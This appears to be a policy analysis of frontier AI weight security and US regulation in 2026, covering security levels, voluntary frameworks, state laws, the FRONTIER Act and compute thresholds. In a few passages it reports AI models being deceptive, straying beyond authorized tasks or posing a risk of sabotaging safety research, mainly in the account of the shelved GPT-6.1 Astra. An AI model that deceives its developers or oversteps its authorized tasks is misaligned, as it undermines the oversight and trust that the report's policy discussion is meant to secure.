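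Known lapses in 2026 give a further, imperfect indication of how secure AI companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April, on the day its limited release began. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about the model and then the source code of its programming tool. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that participants in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September. This is partly a sign that security is working, since RAND lists such programs among its SL2 measures. None of these accounts describes a theft of weights, but an outsider trying to steal them would start with openings like these.

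Nevo found that in their 2025 frontier AI frameworks, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security benchmark even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* still judged the companies' commitments vague. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "Critical" capability needs extra protection during development, whether or not the company releases it, but the framework gives few details about that protection.

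Outsiders can check very little of this. The SL3 rating comes from unnamed people describing reviews by assessors who, according to Anthropic, never saw inside its systems. The companies choose what to disclose about the rest. An agreed standard would at least give inspectors something to measure against, and federal work on one has begun. The agenda for a July workshop listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data center security (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST study, was published the same month.

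### Why the requirements may have to come before the danger

Suppose that SL5 becomes necessary once models reach a time horizon of H. If preparation takes L months and horizons double every d months, work has to start when the horizon is only

H / 2^(L/d)

As of December 2026, the task force's target is about two to three years away. With two years to prepare and the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer would have to start when models had about 1% of the dangerous horizon. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would have to start at about 9%. Either way, there would seem to be little reason to take such expensive precautions with the models available at that point.

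Early preparation lets a developer decide later, based on tests of models much closer to the ones it is worried about. If the buildings, chips and vetted staff already exist and activation takes six months, the developer can wait until models reach about 32% of the dangerous horizon at the current pace, or 55% at the older pace.

This is the strongest argument for setting requirements before anyone needs them. If a law required SL5 only after proof of danger, no company could comply for years. Nevo wrote in 2025 that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, expects that on the default path SL5 will arrive only after AI has automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues designed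 their standard mainly for a developer approaching that point, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028.

Attackers are also improving. RAND's experts judged what criminals and states could do in 2024, and warned that some of those judgements might change substantially. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. If AI gives a criminal group some of the skills of a state agency, a company that leaves its defences unchanged can fall below SL3. Defenders get the same tools, but Nevo expects them to adopt these more slowly because they must test and approve changes to important systems.

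The calculation is limited because time horizon is a poor measure of danger, and nobody knows the value of H or whether a model that justifies SL5 will arrive. The argument also supports preparing for SL5 better than it supports operating at SL5 now. Nevo and the task force both ask for the option of SL5, which costs less than operating at that level and leaves the decision open. The argument applies mainly to measures that take a long time to put in place. A law could require developers to plan sites, chips and staffing early, and leave quicker measures until a model crosses a capability threshold. Building early is still risky, because a company could spend years on a secure facility designed for chips or training methods that it no longer uses.

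### What high security costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" in funding. Under Nevo's proposal, the government would own the facilities, and small pilots would come first. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, also recommends a small pilot to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs, so Nevo's figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The sum is large even for a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, but it is not obviously out of reach for the industry and the government together. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, which would make public money easier to justify.

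The burden of SL4 is harder to express in dollars, because RAND describes it mainly as lost productivity and convenience, well beyond what SL3 requires. Its experts disagreed about how much would be lost. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Letting researchers use a model through a restricted interface that prevents copying would resolve part of the conflict.

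The daily burden would be heavier at SL5. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside the enclaves. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues concede could make such training infeasible. Staffing may be even harder. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that AI companies depend heavily on foreign engineers, that government clearances take too long, and that few researchers would move to a remote desert site. Thiergart also thinks that separating teams as strictly as secret government programs do would slow research prohibitively.

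Thiergart also asked whether a company could serve customers at SL5 at all. The draft standard covers development, training and internal use on a network that the public cannot reach. Once a developer copies the weights to ordinary data centers to sell access, a spy can attack those data centers instead. The full standard therefore best suits models that a developer has not yet released or will never release. For a commercial product, SL4 may be the highest practical level until someone develops better hardware.

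### What weight security cannot stop

No one needs to steal weights that a developer has published, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model. Open-weight Chinese models are only months behind closed American ones in the British institute's tests, so even perfect security at American companies might delay the spread of a given capability by less than a year. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. The length of the delay does not affect the case for protection against sabotage. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage grows as competitors become more evenly matched, because damaging a rival's model can then decide who leads.

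A competitor can also copy a model's behavior without touching its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this systematically (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

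Keeping the weights on an isolated network does not stop customers from distilling the model, which means training another model on its answers. Distillation gives the copier less than theft would, however. The copier needs a base model and enough chips to train it, and gets an imitation whose quality depends on the questions it asked. It also cannot distill a model that the developer keeps for internal use. The defences against distillation are the same as those against other misuse by customers, such as identity checks and limits on how much one account can ask. RAND includes some of them in its security levels from SL3 upward.

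Research ideas are harder to protect than weights or outputs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of those methods. A cap on outgoing data can keep terabytes of weights from leaving, but it cannot stop an employee from remembering an idea and taking it to another company.

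## Why company promises and state laws may not be enough

If a foreign government steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the developer loses a trade secret, but the hospitals lose far more. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Externalities give even a careful company a reason to spend less on protection than the public would want.

### A simple model of underinvestment

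Suppose that a developer spends s dollars a year on security, and that the chance of a theft that year is

p(s) = p0 · e^(-ks)

where p0 is the chance with no spending and k sets how quickly spending reduces it. If a theft costs L, the expected cost for the year is s + p(s)·L. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when k·p0·L·e^(-ks) = 1. The best level of spending is therefore

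s* = ln(k·p0·L) / k

The numbers below are invented. In this example, p0, the chance of theft, is 0.2, and each $100 million spent on security halves the risk. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion.

| Loss the company counts | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of theft | Society's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, $5 billion | About $280 million | 2.9% | $1.4 billion |
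| Society's, $50 billion | About $610 million | 0.29% | $140 million |

Spending about $330 million more on security would save society about $1.3 billion a year. The company would pay the full cost and get back only $130 million of the saving, so it has no financial reason to spend the extra money. But even a company that counts only its own losses would cut the risk from 20% to under 3%. Under the model, a developer would therefore take security seriously but stop too soon, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that developer from one that does enough.

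Competition widens the gap. If every dollar of security also costs the company a dollar in lost progress against its rivals, the amount that best serves its own interests falls by $100 million, to about $180 million. The possibility of bankruptcy also lowers this amount, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. As capabilities grow, the best level of spending rises by another $100 million each time the loss from a theft doubles, so a budget that was right last year can be too small this year.

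The smooth curve is the least realistic part of the model. A half-finished isolated network may stop almost nobody, so a company that has to pay for the whole network to get much benefit might sensibly stay at SL3 rather than pay for part of SL4. The model also leaves out anything that makes a company care about harm to strangers, such as employees who fear a catastrophe, customers who insist on security, or the threat of a lawsuit. These pressures could close the gap without any new law, but the only way to find out whether they do is to look at how companies behave.

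### How voluntary frameworks are meant to work

Most of the evidence on how companies behave concerns frontier AI frameworks, the companies' own written rules for catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability. The company promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed one.

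Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It then needs security controls during development and effective safeguards against misuse before release. Nine of the twelve companies had such thresholds, eleven covered the protection of weights, and eight described conditions under which they would stop developing a model. These counts include every framework that addresses the subject, whether its promises are vague or strict.

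Advocates want the same principle in federal law. Anthropic (2026) reports that the approach partly worked. Its framework led its staff to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company put its third tier of safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and state legislators later borrowed the idea.

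### Where commitments gave way

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a promise to pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment. It also moved SL4 from the company's own future commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

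Anthropic's main argument was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. This is the rivalry effect from the model above, described by a company that experienced it. But a company has an interest in presenting its own retreat as unavoidable, and Williams and Freund point out that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation than it had.

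The second reason is that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem that a law could also run into. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The old framework also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A government tester would not share that incentive but would face the same ambiguous evidence.

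The change was smaller than it first looked. The old framework let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones, so the promise to pause had always been conditional. The company kept its existing protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more favorable view, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic also lists three further versions of the framework between early April and late May. Such frequent changes are reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but they give outsiders little to rely on.

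In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a safety report on a new programming model, said the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any previous launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that high cyber risk alone did not require those safeguards, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The group alleged a breach of California law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

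In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place for large-scale internal use. Neither article establishes whether OpenAI broke its promise. But a company that writes its own rule can also say afterwards what the rule meant, and OpenAI's reading was the one that let the release go ahead.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with a release. But the group looks for violations, so it is more likely to notice a broken promise than a kept one. Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that an August 2025 study of 16 companies put average compliance with voluntary commitments at 53%. Outside scorers may miss safeguards that a company keeps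 secret, which is a particular problem when they assess security.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its grades reflect its priorities. The spread matters more than the exact grades because, if theft or misuse of any one frontier model could cause a disaster, good conduct by the best company does not make up for poor conduct elsewhere.

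### When companies accepted the cost

Some developers have given up revenue or capability for safety when no law required it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Although OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, it had still held back a model shortly before launch.

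OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal standards can block a release, but weaker evidence that they protect against theft. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Customers do not want a product like that, so OpenAI's commercial interest was fairly close to the public's. The two interests are further apart on theft, since a spy can secretly copy a model that still works well for customers.

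The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot then published the weights in November, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

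Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in are also examples of companies acting with caution. Together, these cases rule out the claim that companies ignore any harm they don't pay for, but they are consistent with the more careful underinvestment argument, that companies make a real but insufficient effort. OpenAI also acted after a public embarrassment and while federal investigators were examining the industry, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its caution was voluntary.

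### Pressure from existing law

General laws already give AI companies some reason to avoid harming others. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic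 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

In the underinvestment model, the threat of a lawsuit increases the loss that a company counts, so the company spends more even when liability is uncertain. If the company expects a one-in-five chance of having to pay for the $45 billion of harm to others, it would count a loss of $14 billion and spend about $430 million a year, which would close almost half the gap in spending.

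Lawsuits are a limited safeguard against theft, though. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a stolen model, let alone prove which developer lost it. Damages are limited to what the company can pay, and litigation takes years.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the rule against deception can discourage companies from making good promises. A company that misses a precise public commitment exposes itself to a charge of deception that it could have avoided by promising less. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to replace firm commitments with goals. The rule against unfair practices applies even without a promise, but how it applies to the security of model weights is much less clear.

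The federal government has also used powers that Congress granted for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, it applied export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay on the June draft of the federal bill, criticizes the decision as improvised and lacking due process for the company, whether or not the danger justified it. If Congress does nothing, the government may therefore keep intervening in this way rather than leave the AI market free.

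### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 turn parts of the voluntary system into law. All three use the 10^26 threshold and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework and follow it. The laws differ mainly on incidents, audits and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
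|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |

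The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the top tier. But FPF notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so a company that violated several duties at once could owe more. Publicity and the risk of a court order probably matter more than the fines.

A larger security gap is in how states define an incident. Their definitions generally depend on actual harm, as FPF points out. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under that provision to tell anyone. The FRONTIER Act would make theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, reportable even if no one was hurt.

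None of the three laws requires a particular level of security. Developers must describe how they protect their weights, but a company that accurately described weak protection could still comply. AEI defends mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. This works well for a company with a detailed framework, but Bullock says xAI satisfies California's law with a bare-bones document written in general terms. New York's financial regulator will have some power to write more detailed rules, but Bullock doubts it could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

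Illinois goes furthest by requiring annual audits. But each developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to set detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being easy on their clients. This is untested because the first audits are due in 2028. Auditors might be stricter than Bullock fears in order to protect their reputations, although developers have the same reason to be careful.

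### What only Washington can supply

A state cannot tell a developer which foreign intelligence service is trying to break into the developer's network. Federal agencies gather that information and classify most of it, and sharing it requires cleared staff and secure channels on both sides. The federal government also controls the security clearances and supporting databases that companies would need to vet employees for the highest security levels. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, and Anthropic cited that judgment when it gave up its more ambitious commitments.

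Federal agencies also have more experience writing technical rules. Bullock argues that this expertise takes years to build and that the federal government should start building it before a crisis. For now, this advantage is mostly potential. The draft Bullock reviewed would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, but Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

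Intelligence sharing, vetting and federal standards do not require Congress to override state laws, but a single national rule does. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The White House makes a constitutional version of this argument. Its March 2026 framework for Congress calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

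Complying with all three frameworks is not yet much of a burden. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in immediate danger, meets all three deadlines. The frameworks overlap so much that one document could satisfy most of their requirements. The burden would grow sharply if states began to demand incompatible safeguards or separate approvals. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state would in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there.

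The case for letting states go further rests partly on history. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how cities first regulated electric power, how states took over from 1907, and how Congress took charge of regulating interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules. In aviation, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services in 1978 but let them keep control of other matters, such as airport zoning. In each case Congress displaced a narrow group of state laws after it understood the technology. State legislatures are also the only ones in the United States that have passed frontier AI laws, and much of the federal bill is based on those laws.

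The historical comparison has a weakness that Bullock partly concedes. Training a frontier model is much more clearly interstate business than burying a local power line, and Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally take the lead. Governments also had decades to divide responsibility for the older technologies. If AI capabilities grow tenfold in a year, a slow exchange between states and Congress may never catch up. But that is a stronger argument for quick federal action than for stopping the states from acting while Congress decides.

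### The dispute over preemption

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without putting much in their place. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, which negotiators later cut to five years. The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department still has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution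 or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that it could cite. The order could still discourage states from regulating AI if they do not want to pay for a lawsuit or risk losing a grant.

In June 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a discussion draft that would bar states from regulating AI development specifically for three years, in exchange for federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that this would turn the current floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

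Which state laws the draft would override depended largely on how courts would read the word "development". The draft exempted rules on how companies offer and use AI after release, but Bullock expected judges to consider a state law's effect rather than its label. The Supreme Court did this with California's ban on selling certain meat, treating the sales ban as a regulation of slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots could be overridden if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

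The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the ban to catastrophic-risk rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower wording in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan leaves unclear whether the clause covers existing laws, because it refers to "new" obligations but names the three existing state laws as examples of its targets.

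The July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so its preemption would be permanent. It would also be immediate, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Illinois could lose its audits before a full federal replacement was working. Congress could prevent this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal one takes effect. Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, had called this kind of one-for-one exchange "a very reasonable compromise".

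On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would defer further to the states by making the federal standard a minimum and keeping stricter state rules. Illinois could then continue its audits and California could demand stronger protection for weights, but developers would lose the single national rule that the July bill had offered. The bill may also lose Republican support, since Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption.

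## Deciding which models and companies the rules cover

The FRONTIER Act uses training compute to decide what it covers, then sorts what it covers by company size. An executive order from June 2026 uses measured hacking ability instead. Each criterion can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one, so the choice among them affects who has to pay for security and which threats go unmonitored.

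### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6·N·D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six. A model with 500 billion active parameters that trains on about 33 trillion tokens therefore needs

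6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations

A developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training data before training begins, so it knows in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold. A capability test can't tell it this early because the model doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act uses this advantage by making a company a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model above 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

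The threshold of 10^26 operations is somewhat arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize its use in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Supporters wanted the bill to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research had found that models above the threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In his veto message, the governor asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". California's later law, SB 53, kept the threshold.

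### Why compute and danger come apart

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for some dangerous skill falls by a factor of three each year. A skill that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, well under the threshold. More compute also buys less than it should when the methods are poor. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

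Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between training compute and capability. In September 2024, the same month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan note beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the proposed threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count reinforcement learning toward the total, but a model with a small total would still fall below the threshold.

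Heavy computation at the time of use, known as inference compute, does not count at all. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and writes a million tokens per attempt, all 60 attempts take about 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of the training threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the system makes up the difference with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. None of the European, American and British thresholds that Ansari compares account for this.

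Distillation lets a developer train a model on data generated by a larger one, and so gain abilities that someone else paid to develop. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate that data. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

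Even counting the compute used in training is harder than the formula suggests. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a stranger case, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. They worry that states will answer such questions differently and that companies will arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

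Officials could adjust the operation count for better training methods by using "effective compute", a measure that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. If training became three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. But efficiency differs from one skill to another, so officials would need an agreed way to measure it. They would then face much of the same difficulty as in testing capability directly.

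These criticisms show that compute alone cannot define which models are dangerous. They are weaker against using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, which is the role that both *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and Ansari give it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even for that purpose, a threshold works only if the models below it are not dangerous.

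### How many models exceed 10^26

Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and datasets, the two inputs to the formula. Epoch AI often has to infer compute from benchmark scores instead, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model it estimates to be exactly at the threshold could easily have used half or twice that much compute.

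Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, but only two above 10^26: Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected fewer, with a median of 81 at the end of 2028.

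The figure of 30 is the best available estimate for December 2026, but it comes from a 19-month-old forecast that assumed the largest training runs would keep growing nearly fivefold a year. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. If that trend had continued, the largest run would now be about ten times that size. Either developers have stopped disclosing their biggest runs or they have used the computing power for other things, such as experiments and reinforcement learning.

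A rising number of covered models matters because officials have limited time. If CAISI had to examine 30 models a year on its present budget of $10 million, it could spend about $330,000 on each. With 200 models, it could spend $50,000 on each. Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models while missing dangerous ones that are efficient enough to fall below it.

### Company size

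The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July uses compute to decide whether a developer is covered and money to decide how much it owes.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
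| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, register, and regularly summarize risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a government-licensed auditor to judge whether its protections are adequate |

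The company totals its revenue and spending, including its affiliates', over the preceding 36 months and recalculates both on the first day of each month. A rich company can reach the top spending figure quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although some of that paid for serving customers rather than development.

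A company must pass both money tests to move up a tier. A research laboratory could therefore raise and spend $5 billion, sell almost nothing, and remain in the lowest tier, where it would not need a framework or an auditor. If it kept its model for internal use, it would only have to report incidents such as a theft of weights, because the duty to publish a release report begins when outsiders get access. Congress could close this gap by letting high spending alone qualify a developer as large.

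Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than the bill by basing coverage mainly on the company itself. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025. Legislators can track the finances of ten firms more easily than changes in training methods.

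Supporters of federal oversight compare AI companies to banks. A bank's products can quickly become risky if its controls fail, so many of the rules apply to the bank itself. The government regulates a drug largely as a product, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI developer is more like a bank, because a safe model can become dangerous after a theft, a change in its tools or a lapse in monitoring.

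A rule based on examining one model at a time would miss some of the risks they describe. A company may fail to vet an employee who sabotages its systems, or let a rival government steal a training method. It may also run hundreds of small models that are dangerous only together, or connect a capable agent with little knowledge of biology to a weaker model with extensive knowledge of it.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. OpenAI might have prevented it by monitoring its tests and passing early warnings to its security staff. Rules for the company could have required both steps, but rules about the model's training compute could not.

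Spending is still only a rough guide to danger. It identifies the companies that can afford to develop the most advanced models, but it will miss any that get close by copying. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by only six or seven months. A company-based rule therefore protects the public from new capabilities for a limited time, and another rule has to take over once those capabilities become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules need not be the only kind. They discuss a mixed design, in which a model's properties determine whether the rules cover a company, and the duties then apply to the company's wider conduct. The FRONTIER Act is close to this design.

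### Measured capability

Companies' own frameworks use capability thresholds, while regulators have mostly relied on compute, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes. The main federal exception is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The same agencies must settle how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days (Lennett,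 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license.

The benchmark at least measures a capability officials are worried about. Size alone would not qualify a model, and a small one could qualify if it can break into a hospital's network. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

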